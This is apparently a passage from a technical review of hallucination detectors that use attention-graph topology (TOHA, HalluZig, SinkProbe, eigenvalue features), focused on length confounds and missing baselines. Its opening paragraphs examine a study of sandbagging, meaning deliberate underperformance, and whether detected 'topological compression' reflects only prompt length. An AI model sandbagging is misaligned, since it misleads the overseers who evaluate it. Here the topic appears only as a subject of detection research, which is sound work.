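Tsai and colleagues found that sandbagging prefixes made loops appear earlier, last for a shorter time and cluster more tightly. The peak number of loops was also higher. They call the overall effect "topological compression" and report it in every model they tested with these prefixes.

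The reported scales suggest that length could produce all of this. The number of loops peaks at a distance of about 0.011 with a sandbagging prefix and 0.013 without one. Tsai and colleagues define distance as 1 minus the average attention in the two directions, and they rescale the map so that its largest entry is 1. One of the models, DistilGPT2, has causal attention, so one direction is always zero, the average is at most 0.5, and the distance between different tokens should be at least 0.5. Values near 0.01 would make sense if the program used the attention weights themselves as distances, without subtracting them from 1. The list of processing steps in the main text does end with the averaged weights, although the fuller list in the appendix includes the subtraction.

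If the program did use the weights directly, weak attention would mean a short distance, and typical distances would shrink in proportion to 1/n. In a longer text, loops would appear earlier, last less long and lie closer together, and there could be more of them. For the peak to move from 0.013 to 0.011, the text would have to be about 18% longer, which is 14 extra tokens for a text of 80. A harmless prefix might therefore have the same effect, although this does not prove that length caused the result.

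The most useful control would therefore be a harmless prefix with the same number of tokens. It would also help us interpret the other measurements. Tsai and colleagues report an average bottleneck distance (the largest shift needed to match two barcodes) of 0.0035 between clean and sandbagged inputs in BERT and 0.0052 in RoBERTa. We cannot tell whether these values are large without the corresponding distance between two clean inputs, or between clean inputs with and without a harmless prefix.

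## Prompt–response divergence in hallucination detection

The BERT studies computed features of a whole text. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions from documents in its prompt, a detector can instead measure how the answer connects to the prompt. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) introduced TOHA, a topology-based hallucination detector for this setting. The comparisons with simpler attention features in a revised version, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026), come closer than most to testing whether topology adds information. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

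### How TOHA scores an answer

TOHA starts from the causal attention map of the prompt and response together. The edge between two tokens has distance 1 − a_ij, where i is the later token. TOHA then scores each head in three steps.

1. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero, which merges the prompt into a single point.
2. Find the minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of edges that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens.
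3. Add up the lengths of these edges and divide by the number of response tokens.

The total length is the H0 sum of the altered graph. An earlier version of the measure, designed to compare point clouds, used H1 bars. Bazarova and colleagues chose H0 because it is easier to interpret, so TOHA does not use loops. Below, "divergence" means the total length divided by the number of response tokens.

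Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the response has two, with attention rows (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.05, 0.05, 0.4, 0.2). The first response token attaches to the second prompt token at distance 0.3. The second response token attaches to the first response token at distance 0.6, because its shortest link to the prompt has distance 0.7. The forest has length 0.9, and dividing by the two response tokens gives a divergence of 0.45.

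Bazarova and colleagues use labelled answers to choose heads. For each head, they subtract the average divergence for grounded answers from the average for hallucinated ones. They rank the heads by this difference and average the divergence over the top few, using a validation set to decide how many. The first version of the paper allowed up to six heads, and the revision allowed up to ten. They call the method training-free because it fits no weights, but it needs labels.

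The same heads tend to rank highest across data sets. In both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two heads were among the model's top four on all three data sets. Each model has 1,024 heads, so chance would almost never produce such an overlap. Some heads clearly respond to a difference between hallucinated and grounded answers, but the overlap does not show what that difference is, since a head that responds to prompt length or to concentrated attention would do so on every data set.

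With Mistral-7B, TOHA reached an AUROC of 0.720 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated answers, and 0.867 on the conversational data set CoQA. Both tests used attention heads chosen on the RAGTruth question-answering task. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 others sampled from the model, reached 0.709 and 0.941 but took eight times as long.

### Row maxima and the correction term

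The earlier bound for causal maps has a counterpart here. Linking each response token to the earlier token it attends to most gives a forest, though perhaps not the shortest one. Therefore

divergence = 1 − average row maximum − c, with c ≥ 0

The average covers only the response tokens, and c is the length that the shortest forest saves per token. By the row-maximum identity, c is zero if every response token gives more than half its attention to one earlier token. It can also be zero when this condition fails, as in the example above, where the row maxima are 0.7 and 0.4.

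For a one-token response, c is always zero and the forest has a single edge. The divergence is then exactly 1 minus the token's largest attention weight on any earlier token, which can be calculated without a graph.

With two response tokens, let u₁ and u₂ be their strongest links to the prompt and v the attention that the second gives to the first. Then

c = ½ max(0, min(u₂, v) − u₁)

The correction c is positive only if the first response token has a weak link to the prompt and the second has stronger links to both the prompt and the first token. With u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = v = 0.4, the row maxima alone give a divergence of 0.75, and the forest reduces it to 0.60. Since u₂ and v come from the same attention row, their sum is at most 1, so c cannot exceed 0.25.

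In longer responses, only tokens without a majority link can contribute to c. Each contributes at most the gap between its row maximum and 0.5, divided by the number of response tokens. If five tokens in a 20-token answer have row maxima of 0.3 and the rest have majority links, c is at most 0.05. For comparison, the average difference between hallucinated and grounded answers in Mistral-7B's best heads is about 0.06 on RAGTruth question answering and about 0.2 on CoQA. The correction could therefore affect results on long answers, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

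This gives a simple way to test TOHA. If a logistic regression already includes the average row maximum, adding c improves it exactly as much as adding the divergence, because with that average, either can be calculated from the other. So c contains all the information that the divergence adds to the average row maximum.

There is some reason to doubt that c helps. The quantity is positive when a later token attends both to the prompt and to an earlier response token that is weakly attached. The forest then connects the earlier token to the prompt through the later one, which makes the earlier token look better grounded. But in a causal model the earlier token cannot receive information from the later one, so this connection had no part in producing the earlier token.

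Causal attention creates another mismatch because the model predicts each token from the position before it. The attention used to predict the first response token is therefore in the last row of the prompt, which Step 1 discards. For a one-token answer, the divergence measures only attention computed after the model has produced the answer and omits the attention used to choose it. The divergence may still be informative, but a baseline from the last prompt row would be worth adding.

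A low divergence also does not show that an answer is based on the documents. Suppose the first response token has an attention weight of 0.9 on the first prompt token, and each later response token has a weight of 0.9 on the response token before it. The divergence is then only 0.1, although hardly any attention goes to the documents.

### Divergence against entropy and first-token attention

In the ablation that comes closest to testing whether topological features add information, Bazarova and colleagues train supervised classifiers on different attention features. The table gives the AUROC values they report for Mistral-7B. The MS MARCO column covers the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which takes its questions from MS MARCO.

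| Inputs to the classifier | MS MARCO | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Topological divergence | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Attention entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Standard topological features | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| First-token attention | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For Llama-2-7B, the classifier that uses divergence reaches 0.75 on MS MARCO and 0.96 on CoQA, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the classifier that uses standard topological features. The standard features, such as the sum of the bar lengths and the average vertex degree, are the kind earlier studies used.

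The divergence clearly beats entropy on CoQA. The AUROC gap is 0.20, and even with only 75 hallucinated and 75 grounded test answers, an AUROC of 0.77 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Entropy beats the standard topological features on both data sets, so whatever makes the divergence work isn't shared by barcodes in general.

Part of the divergence's advantage may come from using only the response tokens' rows of the attention matrix, whereas the standard features describe the whole graph, including the prompt. Suppose a five-token answer follows a 400-token prompt. If every response bar lengthens by 0.2, the divergence rises by 0.2, but the mean H0 bar length of the whole graph rises by only 0.0025. Averaging entropy over all rows would dilute changes in the response in the same way. A fair baseline would average entropy, row maxima and first-token attention over the response rows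 alone.

A divergence that outperforms entropy may still not outperform the row maximum, because entropy does not determine the row maximum. For one-token answers, a classifier on the divergence would be equivalent to one on the row maximum, and CoQA answers are often very short. Bazarova and colleagues' sample CoQA prompt has answers such as "Warm smile" and "Tired and hungry".

The 2025 version does contain a nested comparison, but with the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) as the baseline.

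| Inputs to the classifier | Mistral-7B, RAGTruth QA | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth QA | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, linear probe | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.731 | 0.800 |
| Hidden states and standard topological features | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.863 |
| Hidden states and divergence | 0.837 | 0.978 | 0.721 | 0.950 |
| Divergence alone | 0.858 | 0.972 | 0.750 | 0.960 |

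Adding the divergence to hidden states improves the AUROC on CoQA by 0.056 and 0.150 but slightly lowers it on RAGTruth. The CoQA gains may be partly due to a stronger classifier, because the first row (hidden states alone) repeats the linear probe from the paper's main results, while the other rows use classifiers found by an automated search over several kinds of model. The figures are also noisy. Adding hidden states to the divergence lowers the AUROC in three of the four columns, by up to 0.029, even though extra inputs cannot hurt an ideal classifier.

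A method could outperform the hidden-state probe without outperforming the simple baselines. Hidden states carry far more information than a few attention statistics, but the probe uses only the last token's vector from one middle layer, and a linear probe may not be able to recover row maxima or token counts from that vector.

Neither version of the paper reports a classifier that uses token count or row maxima, or one that combines the divergence with entropy and first-token attention. The README of the official code, sb-ai-lab's *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, lists one script for TOHA and another for the baselines, but none for a combined model. We therefore know that the divergence predicts hallucination and beats some simple statistics, but not whether it adds information beyond all of them combined.

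### How the labels favour CoQA

The labels may explain why the scores are much higher on CoQA than on RAGTruth. Human annotators marked the hallucinated words in RAGTruth, and an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span. The divergence is an average over the whole answer, so if 10 tokens of a 150-token answer are hallucinated and their bars are 0.3 longer, it rises by only 0.02.

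For CoQA, Bazarova and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answers and labelled exact matches as grounded. An answer could be labelled hallucinated only if it shared few words with the references, contained none of them, and GPT-4o also judged it a hallucination. A wrong answer that overlaps heavily with a reference is therefore never labelled hallucinated, which removes some of the hardest cases.

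The procedure also makes the labels depend on wording. Reference answers in CoQA often reuse words from the passage, so exact matches should often do so too. A statistic that detects copied words would then separate the two classes well, whether or not it detects falsehood. The proportion of answer words that appear in the passage would be a useful baseline that needs no language model.

### Copying heads and the first token

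The revised paper connects TOHA's heads with copying, in which a head attends to a word in the prompt and helps reproduce text from the prompt. This fits the formula for the divergence. When an answer repeats the passage, such a head has a clear target and a high row maximum, so the bars are short. When the answer departs from the passage, the head has nothing to copy and attends elsewhere.

Bazarova and colleagues drew the forests of hallucinated and grounded answers to see where response tokens attach. In hallucinated answers, many response tokens attached to the first token of the prompt, a technical marker without meaning, and many others attached to apparently random places, a pattern they call "entanglement". They describe attention to the first token as an intuitive sign of hallucination, because the model is not attending to meaningful parts of the context.

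But a new target alone cannot raise the divergence, because H0 bars do not record where a link leads. The table shows four ways a one-token answer could distribute its attention, with the remainder spread thinly over other tokens.

| Case | Share to the source word | Share to the first token | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the passage | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equally strong link to the first token | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
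| Stronger link to the first token | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Weaker link to the first token | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

First-token attention rises in all three departures from copying, but the divergence rises only in the last. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* notes that sinks tend to appear in TOHA's spanning tree because strong attention makes their distances short. A strong sink therefore lowers the divergence. TOHA selects heads in which hallucinated answers have a higher divergence, so in those heads the links to the first token must be weaker, on average, than the links they replace. A smaller correction c could also raise the divergence, but c is zero for one-token answers and limited for other short ones.

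Bazarova and colleagues themselves explain entanglement the same way. If a token spreads its attention evenly over the text, all its weights are small. The edge that attaches it to the forest is then long and could connect it to almost any other token. Such a token also has a low row maximum and high entropy, which are both simple attention statistics.

The poor results of first-token attention are therefore not surprising. An increase in first-token attention can accompany a higher, lower or unchanged divergence, depending on the strength of the link it replaces. A model given both first-token attention and row maxima could tell the four cases apart, including the first two, which have the same divergence.

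### Attention ratios and sink scores

Lookback Lens, another detector for answers based on documents, measures how a response token divides its attention between prompt and response. As *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* defines it, the ratio is

r̄ / (p̄ + r̄)

where p̄ is the token's total attention to the prompt divided by the number of prompt tokens, and r̄ is its total attention to the response divided by the number of response tokens. The revised TOHA paper compares the divergence with attention-ratio features under the same head selection. This is a better control than comparing finished detectors, because choosing the best of 1,024 heads would improve many statistics.

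The ratio and the divergence measure different things. If a response token gives 0.9 of its attention to the prompt, the ratio is the same whether one word receives all of it or 300 words share it equally. In a one-token answer, the divergence would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Conversely, if a token's link of strength 0.6 moves from the prompt to an earlier response token, the ratio changes but the bar's length does not.

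A higher AUROC for the divergence would therefore show that the concentration of attention matters beyond the total share the prompt receives, but not that the forest matters, because the average row maximum also measures concentration. The ratio is also sensitive to length. If a token gives 0.8 of its attention to a 400-token prompt and 0.2 to the response, its ratio is 0.95 when the response has five tokens and 0.91 when it has ten.

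*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals* proposes SinkProbe, a detector that uses an even simpler statistic, the average attention each token receives from later tokens. It passes the highest few values from each head to a logistic regression. In tests on four models and seven data sets, SinkProbe beat other attention-based detectors, including TOHA's divergence, in the vast majority of settings.

This weakens the case for the forest, but the evidence is limited. Several of the data sets contain mathematics problems or factual questions without a supporting passage, while TOHA was designed for prompts with documents. The comparison also evaluates each score separately, so the divergence could still add information to the sink scores. SinkProbe's scores can also depend on length, even though it always uses the same number of values per head. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier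 tokens, the first token's score falls from about 0.3 in a 10-token text to about 0.05 in a 100-token text.

### The full spanning tree

Another ablation in the revised paper replaces the forest with the spanning tree of the whole attention graph, without setting the distances within the prompt to zero. On CoQA with Mistral-7B, the full tree has an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for the divergence. This seems to show that the relation between prompt and response matters more than the overall topology of the attention map.

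In a causal head where every row maximum is above 0.5, however, the full tree consists of the forest plus the prompt's bars. The prompt's bars do not depend on the response, because prompt tokens cannot attend to it. When the prompt is long and the response is short, these bars make up nearly the whole tree.

It is unclear how Bazarova and colleagues normalised the tree, and that choice then affects what the ablation measures. The next table starts with a 400-token prompt, a five-token response and an average bar length of 0.2, then changes one thing at a time.

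| Score | Starting point | Response bars twice as long | Ten response tokens | 440 prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full tree, undivided | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 88.8 |
| Full tree, divided by response tokens | 16.2 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Full tree, divided by the number of bars | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

If they divided by the number of response tokens, as TOHA does, the score mostly tracks the ratio of prompt length to response length. Doubling the response bars, the change that TOHA is supposed to detect, raises it by about 1%. Adding five tokens to the answer halves it. For a prompt of p tokens and a response of r tokens, the exact relation is

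full tree / r = H0 mean × (p + r − 1) / r

An AUROC of 0.75 would then be close to the result of a length baseline, which the paper did not set out to test. It would also imply that hallucinated answers on CoQA tend to be shorter, relative to their prompts, than grounded ones. The answer lengths would be enough to check this.

The tree score would mostly track the total token count if left undivided, and would mostly describe the prompt if divided by the number of bars. In every case, the divergence beats a score that the response hardly affects or affects mainly through its length. This supports restricting the score to response tokens, but it is not evidence that the forest is better than the average row maximum of those tokens.

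The ablation's figures also need checking, because the two models' divergence scores appear to be swapped relative to the paper's main results on both MS MARCO and CoQA. The 0.90 may belong to the other model. If the full-tree scores were not swapped too, the ablation would be comparing one model's divergence score with the other's full-tree score.

### What division by response length leaves in place

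Dividing by the number of response tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, because the forest has one edge per response token. But the length of each edge can still depend on the number of tokens before it. Suppose a head gives one relevant word a logit 5 higher than all other tokens. After the softmax, that word receives 0.60 of the attention in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.23 in a text of 500. The edge length, which is one minus the attention weight, therefore grows from 0.40 to 0.77 even though the logit gap is the same.

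Smaller differences in prompt length also matter. In the same head, lengthening the prompt from 400 to 440 tokens adds about 0.02 to each bar, a third of the average difference between hallucinated and grounded answers in Mistral-7B's best heads on RAGTruth. With a logit gap of 8 instead of 5, the same change would add about 0.01.

Prompt length could easily be related to whether an answer is labeled a hallucination. Each CoQA prompt contains a passage, the earlier questions and answers, and a final question, so questions late in a conversation have longer prompts. These questions may also be harder, because they rely on what came before. If models hallucinate more on them, the longer prompts would make the divergence higher for hallucinated answers, even in a head whose attention doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

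Comparing answers to the same prompt would hold this constant. Researchers could sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that produced both grounded and hallucinated answers, and compare only pairs with equal token counts. They could then rank the answers in each pair by average row maximum and check whether adding c improves the ranking.

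## Response length and loop counts across layers

TOHA divides its score by the number of response tokens. *HalluZig*, which also uses attention graphs to look for hallucinations, counts loops, and the number of loops in its graphs grows roughly with the square of the token count. The paper describes no correction for length. How much this matters depends on how well length alone predicts hallucination. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

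### Detecting hallucinations by length alone

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a reference. When the prompt contained five example answers, the length of a single answer predicted these judgments with an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Using the average length of ten sampled answers raised the AUROC to 0.721 and 0.713. Semantic entropy, an established detector that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.773 and 0.732.

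Some of Llama's result may come from refusals, which the study counts as hallucinations. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A refusal written as a full sentence is longer than a one-word answer, so length may predict hallucination labels partly because it distinguishes refusals from other answers. Length predicted the labels about as well for Mistral, which refused far less often, so refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

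In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues used token count as a baseline for 46 uncertainty measures. Dahlem and colleagues also reported length-only results for responses that came with the benchmarks. The table combines the three studies.

| Data | What counts as a hallucination | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, short answers | A wrong answer or a refusal | 0.69 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.66 (Mistral-7B) |
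| RAGTruth, answers based on documents | At least one unsupported passage | 0.70 (Mistral-7B), 0.60 (Llama-2-7B), 0.75 (Llama-2-13B) |
| PreciseWikiQA, short answers | A wrong answer | 0.64, 0.61, 0.59 (same models) |
| LongWiki, long answers | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 0.50, 0.48, 0.50 (same models) |
| NonExistentRefusal, questions about invented things | Treating the invented thing as real | 0.66, 0.57, 0.87 (same models) |
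| HaluEval | The benchmark's own label | 0.96 |
| MedHallu, medical answers | The benchmark's own label | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | The benchmark's own label | 0.56 |

The relationship between response length and the hallucination label depends on the dataset and how it defines the label. LongWiki gives credit for every supported claim up to a quota, which probably offsets the extra chances for error in a longer answer. Hallucinated responses tend to be longer in HaluEval but shorter in MedHallu, so a detector that learned from HaluEval to flag long responses would tend to be wrong on MedHallu.

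In the tests by Dahlem and colleagues, the models read responses supplied by the benchmark and generate no text. The AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval is therefore a property of the data set and is not evidence that a model writes more when it does not know the answer.

### Labels that depend on length

Many studies label an answer automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the response has m words, the reference has r words, and their longest common subsequence has L words, the score is

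ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (m + r)

Janiak and colleagues follow earlier work in treating responses with ROUGE scores below 0.3 as hallucinations. Since L cannot exceed r, a response with more than 5.67 times as many words as the reference always falls below this threshold, even if it contains the whole reference answer. In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the response is a correct 12-word sentence ending in that year. It scores 2/13, or 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination.

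Length therefore predicts ROUGE labels much better than it predicts the judge's labels. The table gives the AUROC of single-answer length, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model and prompt | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 |

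Without examples to imitate, Mistral often gave long answers. Only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers counted as correct under ROUGE, compared with 39.0% under the judge. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no content. Four repetitions raised a detection AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE labels.

On 200 answers, the judge agreed with human annotators much better than ROUGE did (0.723 against 0.142). However, these answers were deliberately chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them, so the figures exaggerate how often ROUGE is wrong. A judge can also have a length bias, but length performed much worse with judge labels than with ROUGE labels, so at least some of its apparent success came from the labels.

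Human labels can depend on length too, because a single marked passage is enough to make a RAGTruth answer count as hallucinated. Agnimo and colleagues sorted Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth answers by length and found that the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. If every token has the same small chance h of starting an unsupported passage, the probability of at least one such passage in n tokens is about 1 − e^(−hn). The observed increase would then require answers in the longest fifth to be about six times as long as those in the shortest. Length can therefore predict the label even if the error rate per token is the same in long and short answers.

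RAGTruth combines summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data, and the study pools all three. Length may therefore also indicate the task, as it indicated the type of question in *HalluCXR*.

### How HalluZig follows loops through the layers

*HalluZig*, by Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, uses a five-step method to examine how the attention graph changes from one layer to the next.

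1. Average the attention maps of all heads in each layer.
2. Keep the strongest 10% of the weights in each layer as the edges of a graph. The vertices are the tokens, which stay the same in every layer.
3. Between each pair of consecutive graphs, insert their union, which contains every edge that occurs in either of them.
4. Track each loop through this sequence, and record the layers at which it appears and disappears as a bar. Discard bars shorter than five layers.
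5. Convert the remaining bars into a fixed number of inputs for a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

Moving from a layer to its union with the next layer adds edges, and moving from the union to the next layer removes them. Zigzag persistence is named for this alternation. Ordinary persistent homology only allows edges to be added.

A small example has three layers and four tokens. Layers 1 and 2 have the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4, which form a square. Layer 3 has the edges 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 and 3–4, which form a triangle with a tail. Every layer has one loop, so loop counts alone don't show the change. Zigzag persistence records two bars, one for the square and one for the triangle, because the square loses the edge 1–4 in layer 3.

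For the fifth step, Samaga and colleagues compare three encodings. A persistence image is a 32 × 32 grid with a blurred spot for each bar, positioned by the bar's birth and death layers. Persistence entropy reduces all the bars to one number. A Betti curve counts the bars active at each of 32 points along the sequence of layers.

They hypothesize that accurate answers have stable loops that last for many layers, while hallucinations have many short-lived ones. But the method discards the shortest-lived loops as noise. In the tuning experiments, raising the minimum lifetime from 5 layers to 11 hardly changed the AUROC for persistence images (73.4 and 74.1, where chance is 50). Loops that last fewer than 11 layers therefore seem unnecessary for this performance.

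### Loops as shared edges

The graphs in *HalluZig* have no filled triangles, so a loop can end only by losing an edge. It survives from one layer to another if every layer in between contains all its edges. The number of bars that span layers k to m is therefore the cycle rank of the graph formed by the edges that all those layers have in common:

bars from k to m = shared edges − n + components

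The zigzag barcode contains no information about loops beyond what one could get by counting edges and the components of the shared graph. If the method kept every bar, the Betti curve at each layer would equal that layer's cycle rank, which depends mainly on length when the percentage of edges is fixed. Discarding short bars adds information about how stable the edges are.

Loops that last through many layers still become more common in longer texts. Suppose half the edges kept in each layer appear in every layer of some stretch. The possible numbers of loops that last through that stretch are as follows.

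| Tokens | Edges kept per layer | Edges common to the stretch | Loops that last through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 122 | 61 | 12 to 50 |
| 100 | 495 | 247 | 148 to 225 |
| 200 | 1,990 | 995 | 796 to 950 |

If the proportion of common edges is fixed, the number of loops is enough to tell which of the three lengths a text has. Otherwise, the number depends on both length and stability, so a 100-token text with 60% of its edges in common and a 200-token text with 20% in common can each have about 200 lasting loops.

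Familiar attention patterns can produce such loops without any semantic content. Suppose every token links strongly to the first token and to the previous token in all layers. Each pair of neighbouring tokens after the first then forms a triangle with the first token, which gives n − 2 loops that never disappear in a response of n tokens. From 40 tokens upwards, the top 10% can include all these links. The number of lasting loops would then determine the token count exactly. A Vietoris–Rips complex would fill in the triangles, so it would have no loops from this pattern.

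All three encodings pass this effect on to the classifier. Doubling the number of bars, with the same births and deaths, doubles every pixel of a text's persistence image and every value of its Betti curve, and raises its persistence entropy by ln 2. A random forest splits its inputs at thresholds, so it can use any quantity that rises with length as a substitute for length.

### HalluZig's results

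The first test uses FAVA, a set of human-labeled passages. The baseline is the attention score from an earlier detector, LLM-Check. The main results are the best of several runs with different random seeds, and the appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Model | Attention score | Images, best run | Images, mean | Entropy, mean | Betti curve, mean |
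|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.3 | 82.1 | 78.7 ± 3.4 | 70.4 ± 4.5 | 71.6 ± 3.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.2 | 82.6 | 78.9 ± 2.7 | 72.3 ± 4.3 | 72.7 ± 4.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 ± 3.4 | 71.3 ± 3.6 | 73.0 ± 2.5 |

With Llama-2-7B, five runs with a mean of 78.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4 would have a best score of about 82.7 on average, so the reported 82.1 is no better than expected from picking the best run. The mean for persistence images is still above the attention score in all three models. The means for the other two encodings are close to the attention score, and with Llama-2-7B they fall below it.

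The comparison also favours the random forest because it learns from labelled passages, while LLM-Check's attention score uses no labels. Samaga and colleagues took the baseline figures from the LLM-Check paper, which seems to have used a different selection of passages. That paper's two yes-or-no baselines have identical accuracy and AUROC, which suggests equal numbers of hallucinated and accurate passages. The accuracies reported for *HalluZig* are consistent with a test set of 92 passages, about 60% of them hallucinated. With so few passages, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 5 points.

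On RAGTruth summaries, the best runs with Llama-2-7B reached 73.4 for images, 51.5 for entropy and 69.3 for Betti curves, compared with 54.2 for the attention score. Results were similar when the same summaries were run through Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

The question-answering comparison also includes two detectors that Binkowski and colleagues introduced in 2025. AttnEigvals uses the eigenvalues of each attention map, and LapEigvals uses those of the map's graph Laplacian. Both use supervised classifiers, so they are fairer baselines than the attention score.

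| Features | NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.541 | 0.581 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.535 |
| LapEigvals | 0.748 | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| *HalluZig* images, best run | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.641 |
| *HalluZig* images, mean | 0.683 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.621 |

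On average, *HalluZig* does worse than both kinds of eigenvalue on NQ-Open and better on TruthfulQA. But the TruthfulQA results are noisy. GPT-4o-mini divided the answers into groups of 711, 91 and 15, so a test set with a fifth of the answers would have only about 18 from the group of 91.

### The missing length-only forest

Samaga and colleagues report no baseline that uses only length. The most relevant control would be a random forest trained on token count alone, with the same texts, splits and tuning. Comparing it with a second forest trained on both token count and the persistence image would measure how much information the image adds.

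The ablation compares *HalluZig* with ordinary persistent homology computed separately for each layer, and the zigzag version has an F1 score 12.78% higher. This supports the claim that changes between layers matter. It is also weak evidence against a pure length explanation, since length can usually be inferred from single-layer features too. But F1 is hard to interpret on FAVA, because labelling every passage as hallucinated would score 75% on a test set that is 60% hallucinated.

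Two other findings fit either explanation. A forest trained on features from Vicuna-7B also works on features from Llama-3-8B, and vice versa, which Samaga and colleagues take as a sign that models have similar topology when they hallucinate. They also get nearly full performance from the first 70% of layers. A length detector would have both properties, because a passage that is long for one model is long for the other and has the same token count in every layer.

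Length-only results from the other studies suggest that the answer may differ between data sets. On NQ-Open, Janiak and colleagues report that length alone gives an AUROC of 0.616 without examples in the prompt and 0.686 with them. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B and the same judge model as *HalluZig*, whose images average 0.683. A length baseline could therefore plausibly match *HalluZig*'s score, but the similar scores do not show that *HalluZig* measures length, because the prompts, sampling temperatures and treatment of refusals differ.

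For RAGTruth, the evidence points the other way. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, token count has an AUROC of 0.60 for Llama-2-7B's answers, compared with the 0.734 that *HalluZig* reports for summaries. Persistence entropy also rises with the number of bars, yet it performs near chance on these summaries. Neither comparison is decisive, because the 0.60 figure covers all three RAGTruth tasks, and a forest with deep trees and a single input can overfit enough to miss a weak signal. No length-only result is available for FAVA, where *HalluZig* has its highest scores.

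If the graph kept only a fixed number of each token's strongest links, the number of edges would grow in proportion to length instead of its square, and dividing the loop count by n would remove most of its growth with length.

### Laplacian eigenvalues of a causal map

The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix with a degree for each token. A causal map has only zeros above the diagonal, so L does too. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which gives

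λ_i = d_i − a_ii

Each eigenvalue in LapEigvals is therefore a token's degree minus the attention it gives itself. If the degree measures how much attention a token receives, LapEigvals lists the attention each token receives from others, up to normalisation. The eigenvalues in AttnEigvals are the self-attention shares a_ii. On NQ-Open, these simple attention statistics did better than the average run of *HalluZig*'s persistence images.

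How much length matters depends on how the degree is defined. If d_i were the sum of row i, it would always be 1. If it is the total attention that token i receives, the degrees sum to n. Dahlem and colleagues attribute LapEigvals' dependence on length to this growth of D. Dividing each total by the number of tokens that can attend to token i reduces the effect in some heads. The table shows the first token's eigenvalue in two idealised heads, one with even attention and one in which every later token places 0.8 of its attention on the first token.

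| Degree | Head | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention received | Even | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 |
| Total attention received | First-token sink | 7.2 | 79.2 | 799.2 |
| Average attention received | Even | −0.71 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Average attention received | First-token sink | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Averaging nearly removes the effect of length when attention concentrates on a sink, but not when it is spread evenly. The number of eigenvalues can also reveal length. The version of LapEigvals that Samaga and colleagues ran keeps the 50 largest eigenvalues, but a single attention map has fewer than 50 if the text has fewer than 50 tokens.

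LLM-Check's attention score has a similar problem. It uses the determinant of the attention map, which for a triangular matrix is the product of each token's attention to itself. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, token i's attention to itself is 1/i, so the logarithm of the determinant falls from −15.1 at 10 tokens to −363.7 at 100. Dividing by the number of tokens still leaves a difference, −1.5 against −3.6. Agnimo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the score and the token count. The score, which is the main baseline for *HalluZig*, may therefore also contain information about length.

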